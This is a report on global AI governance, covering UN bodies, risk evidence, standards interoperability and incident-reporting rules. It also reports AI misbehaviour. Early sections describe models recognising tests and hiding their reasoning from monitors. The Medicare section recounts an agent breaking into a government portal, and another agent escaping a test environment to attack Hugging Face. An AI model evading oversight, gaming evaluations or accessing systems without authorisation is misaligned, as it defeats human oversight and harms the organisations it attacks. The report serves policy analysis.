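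Testing before release may miss such problems because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing.

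If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. The model may behave worse outside the test, but if it misbehaves even when it knows it is being tested, it will probably misbehave elsewhere too. Testers can try to make their tests more realistic or to monitor a model's written reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

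### False information and jobs

The best evidence on persuasion comes from very large experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain before and after they discussed political issues with chatbots. Extra training raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary chatbot moved opinions by 6 points out of 100, a 51% improvement would make that about 9.

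The evidence that AI can persuade people is strong, but the evidence that it has changed elections is weak and disputed. Most voters won't spend ten minutes talking politics with a chatbot, as paid volunteers will. The Scientific Panel cites researchers who identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, a small number compared with the volume of ordinary political lies. The panel also acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how effects on individuals add up to effects on a society.

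Studies of how AI is affecting jobs have reached different results even for the present. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15% in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both results could be right, because the studies covered different workers and periods, and Danish employers may have responded differently. The Scientific Panel also warns that "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do, makes layoffs blamed on AI hard to interpret.

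### The evidence dilemma

Both scientific reports describe an "evidence dilemma", but in slightly different ways. The Scientific Panel stresses that by the time officials have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. The idea goes back at least to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time people know them.

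AI makes the problem worse because it changes so quickly. In November 2026 the research organisation METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would double five times during a study that took 18 months from design to publication. By the time officials read the study, new agents could handle tasks 32 times as long as the tested agents could.

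When Guterres presented the Panel's report, he told governments "do not wait", according to the UN transcript. The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, though it comes close when it writes that agentic AI "demands action". Scientists can establish how fast models improve, but the choice between acting now and waiting also depends on what a measure costs and who would be harmed by a mistake.

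### The case for precaution and the case for waiting

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under the declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. Some decisions about AI are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights.

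Supporters of acting before the evidence is complete can point to the Montreal Protocol. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer in September 1987, while scientists were still gathering the measurements that confirmed what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The governments were right about the cause, and they tightened the limits as evidence improved. But they were regulating a few known chemicals for which manufacturers could develop substitutes, and nobody can list the dangerous abilities of next year's AI models with the same confidence.

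The EU's experience is a better argument for waiting. The first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI by intended purpose and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on them, which they could do because the Act had not yet passed. Changing a law already in force takes longer, and companies that have paid to comply with it may resist.

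In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will take decades to spread through the important parts of the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt. They want governments to gather evidence and make society more resilient, for example by strengthening cyberdefences, instead of restricting AI because of speculative dangers. Both also contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, so scientists can agree on much of the evidence and still disagree about policy. Their argument about slow adoption is more convincing for hospitals and courts than for hackers, who can use a new tool without anyone's approval.

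It is a mistake to ask for one level of proof for every measure. Roughly, a measure is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* the share of it that the measure would prevent, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the measure. Suppose a cyberattack would cost $5 billion. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and halves the expected damage is worthwhile if the chance of the attack exceeds 0.4%. A ban that costs $2 billion and prevents the attack entirely is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 40%. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% should support the rule and oppose the ban.

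The formula is least useful for the largest risks. If *L* is the end of civilisation, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any measure to prevent it, and nobody has a reliable way to tell one chance in a hundred from one in a million. An official who applied the formula to such a risk could justify a world government as easily as a safety test. The value of *r* is often a guess too. The Scientific Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence of how well they work in practice.

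The formula favours measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce evidence. For example, a government could require developers to report incidents for three years, then keep the rule or let it lapse. The harm from abuse imagery is certain enough to justify strict prohibitions now. The evidence on jobs supports better statistics and help for young workers, but not yet a tax designed for mass unemployment.

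### What the UN's consultation can show

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN asked governments and everyone else for their priorities and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Answers to this question don't show that governments care less about safety than their citizens do.

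The OECD (2026) reproduced the question in its own submission. Respondents saw seven themes and could select up to four that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement". The themes were:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- interoperability of governance approaches
- human rights
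- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Respondents could therefore choose both safety and capacity-building, as CCIA (2026), an American technology industry association, did. If, for example, 80 out of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 78 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though most governments had also chosen safety. ITU's announcement gives no percentages, so the real gap could be that small or very large.

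The wording also combined two questions, which themes are most urgent and which ones the respondent works on. A development ministry might consider cyberattacks the greatest danger and still tick capacity-building, since that is its job. Respondents who ticked safety also meant different things by it. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites growing evidence of harm and criticises reliance on voluntary measures. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) includes cybersecurity and reliability under safety in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

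The respondents were also not a representative sample, since they chose to reply. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. Even if every UN member had sent one, governments would account for only about 13% of 1,500 submissions, so a combined total would mostly reflect other people's views. The consultation is decent evidence that safety matters to many organisations outside the rich countries, but poor evidence of what any government would give up for it.

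### Whether the priorities compete

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tests a complaint campaigners sometimes make, that talk of future catastrophes distracts people from present harms. In survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about bias or false information, which concerned them more throughout. Attention may be scarcer in a ministry, where officials have limited time.

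Some spending serves several priorities. The Scientific Panel describes machine translations from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". Paying Tigrinya-speaking nurses to test medical software would build local capacity, protect patients and help a neglected language. An agreement that gives outside testers access to a model can also cover tests for both hacking and sexual images of children, though the two kinds of test need different experts and legal permissions.

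The saving has limits because the specialist who can judge whether a model helps to make a virus has different skills from the lawyer who can help a family fight a wrongful fraud accusation. If a regulator can afford only one of them, the lawyer is probably the better choice in most small countries, because other governments can share the results of their model tests but are unlikely to represent the family.

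Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is desirable in itself, and for putting opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights at the Dialogue. The organisers might reply that safety and capacity support each other. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw agreement on building "capacity, not access alone". Such agreement helps only if governments also fund people who can reject an unsuitable product.

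Open-weight models involve a trade-off that more funding cannot remove, because the openness that lets a hospital in Dakar adapt a model to Wolof also lets a criminal remove its safeguards. The Scientific Panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of these models as "almost none". A rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would leave the hospital with less capable ones. That may be acceptable today if those models are good enough for its work, but the Senegalese government would reasonably want a say in where the limit is set.

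## Whether tests, standards and incident reports can work across different national laws

If Senegal and France set different limits on the same AI model, its developer may have to run two sets of tests and write two sets of documents, and neither government can easily use what the other has learned. In governance, *interoperability* means that countries can recognise each other's terms, tests and evidence without having identical rules. An expert group of the Internet Governance Forum, which the UN convenes every year, uses the word more broadly, for any way that different efforts to govern AI could work together to achieve more. Governments as different as Pakistan's and Lithuania's say they want interoperability, but agreeing on what it would require is harder.

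### Shared terms, comparable tests and accepted results

Suppose Kenya and Brazil both regulate software that reads chest X-rays. They have shared terms if both mean the same thing by "high-risk" and by a "missed" tumour. They have comparable tests if hospitals in both countries try the software on similar X-rays and count mistakes in the same way, so that a doctor in São Paulo can interpret a 4% error rate measured in Nairobi. They have *mutual recognition* if Brazil's regulator accepts the Kenyan result without making the company repeat the test. Recognition is risky without comparable tests, and tests are hard to compare if the testers count different things.

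Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries already accept security certificates issued by other members for computer products such as firewalls and smart cards. Some members issue certificates and others only rely on them, as a small state might want to do with AI. But in 2014 the members limited automatic recognition mostly to the less demanding checks, so a government that wants a more thorough one usually has to arrange it at home or make a separate deal.

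AI regulators have not yet agreed on what their terms mean. An adviser from the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates told the United Nations session on trustworthy AI that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". The same model can therefore be classed as high-risk in one country and lightly regulated in another.

### What "transparency" means in the ISO standard and the EU's AI Act

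Syed Ahmed of Infosys described a more specific difference at the same session, between ISO's explainable models and the EU's system logs. The machine-generated United Nations transcript has him mentioning "ISO 22982" as a place to start, but he probably meant ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard on AI terms.

His contrast does not quite match either text. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a system as transparent when appropriate information about it, such as its data sources, limitations and design choices, is available to the people concerned. It defines explainability separately, as the ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. A company could make a model transparent in this sense by documenting it thoroughly, even if nobody could explain any of its answers.

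The AI Act spreads what people might call transparency over at least four duties:

| Duty | Article | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| Design a high-risk system so that its users can interpret the results, and supply instructions | 13 | The organisation using it |
| Make a high-risk system record events automatically | 12 | Whoever has to investigate a problem |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and label deepfakes | 50 | The public |
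| Explain the system's part in certain decisions with serious effects | 86 | The person affected |

The Act covers logs under "record-keeping", and its introductory text describes transparency as including both traceability and explainability. The Act therefore calls for explanations as well as logs. The ISO standard distinguishes transparency from explainability.

Ahmed's practical point is still right. An official who matched the two texts by their headings would conclude that a well-documented product meets the EU's requirements, when the company might still have to provide logs, labels and explanations. Infosys found that an AI model could roughly match rulebooks quite easily, but the work became hard two or three levels of detail further down, where each requirement has to correspond to something an engineer does.

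### Why a common core saves work

Doing this for every pair of countries would be a huge task. If all 193 UN members had their own rulebook, the number of pairs would be

193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528.

If each country instead mapped its rulebook to one common core, there would be 193 mappings, and a country that changed its law would have to revise one mapping instead of 192. These numbers are illustrative, because many countries have no AI rulebook, EU members share one, and few companies sell everywhere. But even 40 rulebooks would need 780 mappings if each were matched to every other, compared with 40 if each were matched to a common core.

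Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem. Ravin Thambapillai, who runs the software company Credal, told the United Nations session that connecting an AI system to an organisation's other programs used to take custom work each time. In November 2024 Anthropic published a common format for these connections, the Model Context Protocol, and within about 18 months it had become the usual method. However, its designers had not properly worked out how to check whether an agent has permission to act, so the format spread with this gap and they had to add such checks later.

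A common form also loses information, because it can include only what countries have agreed to put in it. China's test for content that violates "core socialist values" has no Canadian equivalent, so a common form would either omit it or include a box that only one country fills in. A common form is most useful for facts that nearly every regulator needs, such as the model version, the test date, the languages, the number of questions and who marked the answers.

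### What ISO and IEC standards can certify

ISO and IEC are the obvious bodies to write much of this core. Their joint subcommittee, SC 42, has worked on AI since 2017. A national standards body or the committee itself proposes a subject, which goes ahead only if enough members support it and send experts. The experts write a draft, national bodies comment on successive versions, and each country has one vote. Approval usually takes two thirds of the votes cast by participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

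Developing a standard often takes about three years. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double ten times in that period. Committees can therefore standardise terms and record-keeping, which change slowly, more easily than the questions in a test for dangerous abilities.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, is the one companies most often mention to customers. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks whether it has an AI policy, assigns responsibility to named people, assesses risks and effects on people, monitors its systems and corrects problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

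The auditor examines the company's management and does not certify its products. Suppose a firm decides that one dangerous answer in 100 is acceptable for its medical chatbot, records its reasons and monitors the rate carefully. The firm might well get the certificate, but a health ministry with a stricter limit would be right to reject the chatbot. The certificate would still save the ministry some work, because it is evidence that the firm keeps the records a tester would want to see.

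The EU decided it could not adopt the international standards as written. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by researchers at the European Commission, explains that the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, while existing international standards often treat risk as a danger to an organisation's own objectives. European standards bodies began writing their own quality management standard. A company that sells in Europe and elsewhere may need to follow both the European and international standards, though it can use many of the same records for each.

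### The Hiroshima Process and ASEAN's framework

The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary 11-point code for developers of advanced AI. The points include testing for risks before and after release, publishing a system's abilities and limits, protecting models from theft, and sharing information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD launched a seven-part questionnaire on how companies follow the code. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered in the first round, and the OECD published their answers.

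Customers and regulators can now compare companies' answers to the questionnaire. But the OECD does not verify the answers and there is no pass mark, so the comparison does not show whether the companies' systems are equally safe. France's delegate told the United Nations session in July 2026 that 56 companies had signed up to the principles, and Japan's delegate said that roughly 70 countries and regions had endorsed them.

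Japan and ASEAN countries, Singapore in particular, are comparing the Hiroshima framework with ASEAN's framework for advanced AI, according to Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government. They found some gaps but many more points in common, and attributed most of the gaps to social or cultural differences. This is encouraging, but it is an easy case because both frameworks are voluntary, so a company loses nothing if officials declare two clauses equivalent. If one of the texts were a law with fines, its regulator would examine the gaps much more closely.

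### The joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes has worked on comparable tests since it began. In a pilot in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, faithfulness to a text and ability in several languages. Singapore then led a larger exercise with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The exercise produced results in June 2025, and the participants described it in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

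Testers examined two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to get around the models' safeguards. An AI model judged each answer, and people who knew the language reviewed the judgements. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to get around them.

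The institutes' tests of the two models also showed that the AI judge was less reliable in some languages than in others, which can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose a model gives 50 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions in English and 60 in Telugu. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers in English but only 70% in Telugu, and it wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers in both. It will report about 64 unsafe answers in English and 61 in Telugu, so the model will appear slightly safer in Telugu when it is actually less safe. Two countries could therefore follow the same written method and still get figures that are not comparable.

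A third exercise, in July 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Testers found that they needed to read the steps an agent took as well as its final result, since an agent that didn't complete a harmful task may have tried and failed rather than refused. The exercises have made tests more comparable, but none obliged members to accept each other's results. Mutual recognition would require a separate decision.

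Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, told the United Nations session that weather services, which have exchanged data for more than 150 years, can check each forecast against the actual weather. AI testers rarely get such prompt feedback. Their closest equivalent is a record of what went wrong after a model was released, which depends on people reporting problems.

### What governments require people to report

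The OECD defines an *AI incident* as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items for a report, including the date, the kind of harm, its severity, the people affected and the AI system involved. Only seven are essential, so that a small organisation can file a report without knowing how the model works. Governments are not required to use the framework.

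Existing rules differ in who has to report, to whom, about what and how fast:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Developer to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | Two to 15 days; five for a cybersecurity breach |
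| California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) | Developer to the state's emergency office | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents | Network operator to Chinese authorities | Serious incidents on its own network | Usually four hours; one for critical infrastructure |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Holder of the data to the privacy regulator and the people affected | Breaches of personal information likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |

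Australia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* also requires ransomware reports, but only from organisations that have paid an attacker.

One event may require three reports under these rules, or none. The Emirati adviser told the United Nations session that when a safety failure occurs in one country, there is no guaranteed way for regulators elsewhere to learn from it before the failure happens again. Latvia's delegate described a problem that most of the rules would not cover. Developers collecting text to train a European language model had to remove millions of articles that came from a coordinated disinformation network, and they had no channel to warn other developers.

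### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

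OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of earlier agent runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, began checking it after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

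None of the rules above clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. The Privacy Act puts the duty on the organisation that holds the data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Nobody had paid a ransom, so any duty to report ransom payments did not apply. California's definition probably did not apply either, because nobody was hurt. The EU's code might have covered the breach as a cyberattack by a model, but OpenAI would have sent that report to Brussels. Under the OECD's definitions, the breach was arguably a hazard rather than an incident.

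Criminal law was no clearer, because offences of unauthorised access generally depend on what a person knew and intended. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

OpenAI almost certainly knew that such breaches were of public interest. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's guide, notes that on 21 July OpenAI had reported that another agent escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand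 more of the facts. He said it had since learned that it was better to give a warning with partial information.

### What a shared reporting rule would have changed

Suppose the United States and Australia had both required developers to notify the government of any affected country within 72 hours of discovering a breach, through a contact point staffed at all hours.

| Stage | Actual delay | Delay under the rule |
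|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it (19 June to 12 August) | 54 days | 54 days |
| From the record to the email (12 August to 10 September) | 29 days | Up to 3 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office (10 to 19 September) | 9 days | Perhaps 1 day |
| Total | 92 days | About 58 days |

The rule would have saved about five weeks, or somewhat more if OpenAI's staff had found the breach before 12 August. The longest delay, of 54 days, would have remained because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. To shorten that delay, governments would have to require developers to monitor agents that can reach the internet, which is more a safety duty than a reporting duty.

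Such monitoring can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of past data for similar cases. A smaller developer could not afford that, but it would also have far less data to search. Watching agents as they work should be cheaper than examining their records months later.

A deadline does not guarantee a prompt report. An audit of Services Australia found that the agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of the 165 breaches it notified to the privacy regulator over seven years, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI, which apparently had no duty to report, did so 29 days after its internal record. A short first notice, with details to follow, would be easier to send on time than a complete account, but regulators would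 have to accept some early reports that turn out to be wrong.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Australian prime minister's department, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures were suited to handling malicious attacks but were not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents like this one. Among its recommendations is that the government consider requiring AI systems' misbehaviour to be reported within a fixed time.

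On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI regulator and compulsory reporting (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The regulator could penalise companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or refuse independent checks of their models. Developers would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing how they manage them (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government intends to legislate in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome compulsory reporting, perhaps because they prefer one clear duty to public anger over each delay.

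An Australian law would not help Fiji if the next break-in by an AI agent were at a hospital there. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. If those organisations were in 30 countries with 30 different forms and deadlines, the company's lawyers would spend the first days after an incident working out what to send to whom. With a common form, they could send the same facts everywhere, and each government could decide how to respond. Other agencies with similar software could then check for the same flaw, though governments would have to keep the technical details confidential until the software's maker had fixed it.

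### Costa Rica's "minimal viable interoperability"

Paula Bogantes, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired the United Nations session, made a five-part proposal for governments to work on before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The parts range from shared terms to tests in many languages. Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later, and countries could introduce the parts at a pace that suits their institutions.

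Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from a British think tank, supports the idea because these measures are technical and groups of states could take them even while the major powers are at odds. In January, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a more ambitious single framework with annexes for governments to negotiate, including a common approach to evaluating frontier models. Costa Rica's version would require less and could start sooner.

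Officials could assemble most of it from existing work: terms from ISO/IEC 22989, documentation from the OECD's questionnaire, an incident form from the OECD's 29 items, and methods for multilingual tests from the network of institutes. Risk classes are the exception, because calling a system "high-risk" in the EU brings legal duties, and another government that adopted the label would have to decide whether to adopt the duties too. A conversion table is more realistic by May than a common list. It could show, for example, that one country's "high-impact" software roughly corresponds to another's "high-risk" software.

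### Whether compatible rules would sink to the weakest

The Emirati adviser warned the United Nations session that a single standard could become the lowest common denominator, harming innovation and national interests. People who want strict rules similarly worry that governments will agree only on what the most reluctant government already does.

Shared terms and forms carry little of this risk because they do not set a limit. Suppose testers in Singapore find that 12 of 1,000 answers a medical chatbot gives in Malay are dangerous, or 1.2%. If Malaysia allowed at most 1% and Brunei at most 2%, Malaysia would reject the chatbot and Brunei would accept it based on the same test. Neither country would have to pay for a second test or change its limit.

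When countries accept each other's approvals, companies can seek out the most lenient examiner. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant similar to one that had poisoned patients with metal debris. They took it to several of the private bodies that can approve medical devices for the whole EU, and found one in Slovakia that was prepared to approve it. Because a manufacturer needed only one approval, the most lenient body could decide which devices were available to surgeons across the EU. The EU has since tightened its supervision of these bodies. Without similar supervision, an international arrangement for approving AI systems would encourage developers to look for lenient examiners too.

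Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, has said that incompatible national rules allow developers to move their activities to countries with weaker oversight. Governments can get much of the benefit of cooperation at little risk if they share evidence, including test questions and raw answers, and each make their own decisions.

### Whether they would export the rules of a few

Pakistan's delegate supported interoperability on condition that it connect different systems without making "the rules of a few" binding on everyone else. Bangladesh's delegate made a similar point about standards that a few countries develop and many have to apply.

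The objection that countries have unequal influence over international standards is harder to answer. Each country has one vote on an ISO standard, but a country that cannot spare an expert for three years of meetings has little influence over what the standard says, while a large technology company can send several experts. International standards can also acquire legal weight, because under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members are supposed to base product regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. How far that applies to AI services is uncertain, but a country could come under pressure to follow a standard it did not help write.

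Staying out of the standards committee would not give Pakistan much more say, because a company's own format may be adopted instead. The Model Context Protocol, for example, spread before anyone outside the industry had voted on it. Pakistan is still better off with one vote on a slow committee than with none on a fast one in California, provided that somebody pays for its experts to attend.

The objection is weakest against incident reports. A country with no testers of its own benefits greatly from learning that an AI agent has broken into software the country also uses, and it can still choose how to respond. The objection is stronger against common tests. Kenya was the only African participant in the network's multilingual exercise, and the Swahili prompts were translations, which the testers found could miss local meaning. To test how a system handles a mobile-money transfer to the wrong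 number, someone in Tanzania would have to write the question. If each country could add a hundred questions of its own to a common set, results on the common questions would remain comparable, and other countries might discover risks they had not thought to test for.

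## Whether a forum of all UN members can produce rules that are followed

Governments planned the July 2026 Global Dialogue with nothing to vote on, unlike a standards committee, where Pakistan has a vote even if it struggles to send an expert. Governments disagree about whether a forum like the Dialogue can ever lead to rules that companies and states follow.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

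World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact is not legally binding. It covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. Governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue about it, as the expert group Guterres appointed had recommended.

Governments then needed eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The four-page text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Scientific Panel the job of summarising existing research in one report a year and lets it add short briefs on single subjects. The Global Dialogue meets annually for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two ambassadors, one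 from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose its main topics and write a summary. The Secretary-General has to find staff for both bodies "within existing resources", so they depend heavily on donors.

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the scientists may write that safety tests miss harmful answers in Swahili, but not that governments should block models not yet tested in Swahili. The Panel will not set rules or enforce standards, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. Its co-chairs seem content with this limit and, Tanner and colleagues report, declined to make recommendations because doing so would politicise the evidence.

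### How the Assembly chose the 40 experts

Guterres invited applications and recommended 40 people to the Assembly, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

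The General Assembly could have appointed the Artificial Intelligence Panel's members without a vote on 12 February 2026, but the United States asked for a recorded one. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

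The other 72 members did not vote. Members may miss a vote because they quietly disagree, owe dues or have no delegate present. The result therefore shows very little open opposition, but active support from only 61% of members. Ukraine objected to one nominee, a Russian who it said manages a leading state-owned bank. It could not reject him alone because delegations voted on the whole list.

The vote showed that the Assembly can act without the support of the United States, its most powerful member, at least to appoint scientists, who can work without US approval.

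### Why the Dialogue ends in a summary

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format". Negotiating a declaration acceptable to 193 governments would have taken up most of the preparation, and the result might have had as little substance as the New Delhi declaration. Negotiations would also have left companies, scientists and campaigners with a minor role, since only governments can make commitments for their countries. Having no text to sign or refuse probably made it easier for the United States to attend a forum whose creation it had called an overreach.

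The organisers grouped the seven themes of resolution 79/325 into four sessions. According to the United Nations' invitation, governments and outside organisations could apply to co-chair a session. CADE reports that more than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers. Camelli and de Mooij had warned against two days of scripted national statements. The organisers made room for panels, but so many ministers were waiting to speak that the first day's list ran into the second day.

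The drawback of a co-chairs' summary is that governments do not sign it, so it does not commit them to anything. A government that dislikes a sentence can call it the opinion of two ambassadors. Before the meeting, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped that it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online. He was presumably referring to the 1945 conference, where delegates negotiated for two months and agreed on a treaty, the UN Charter.

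### What the co-chairs recorded as agreement

The Geneva co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential.
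- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

The four points do not contain the words "safe" or "safety", although one of the four sessions was about safe, secure and trustworthy AI. They also contain nothing about frontier systems, tests, incident reports or deadlines. A phrase about "inclusive and interoperable approaches" is the closest they come to Costa Rica's proposal for shared terms and forms.

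Delegates discussed these subjects at length, so the co-chairs probably left them out because they did not think governments were close enough to agreement. A list of points of convergence tends to favour statements that few people would dispute, such as support for investment in ministers' own countries. A common test for frontier systems is harder to agree on because it would cost somebody money or limit their freedom.

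Child protection is the most specific of the four points and the most promising basis for a common rule. G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on the same subject three weeks earlier, and a government could accept both texts without choosing between the UN and a smaller group.

### The case for including every country

Camelli and de Mooij accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but they think the UN's advantage is legitimacy, because only the UN can bring together all the governments that regulate AI with the companies that build it and the people it affects. They cite ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Rules written by these companies alone would probably favour them.

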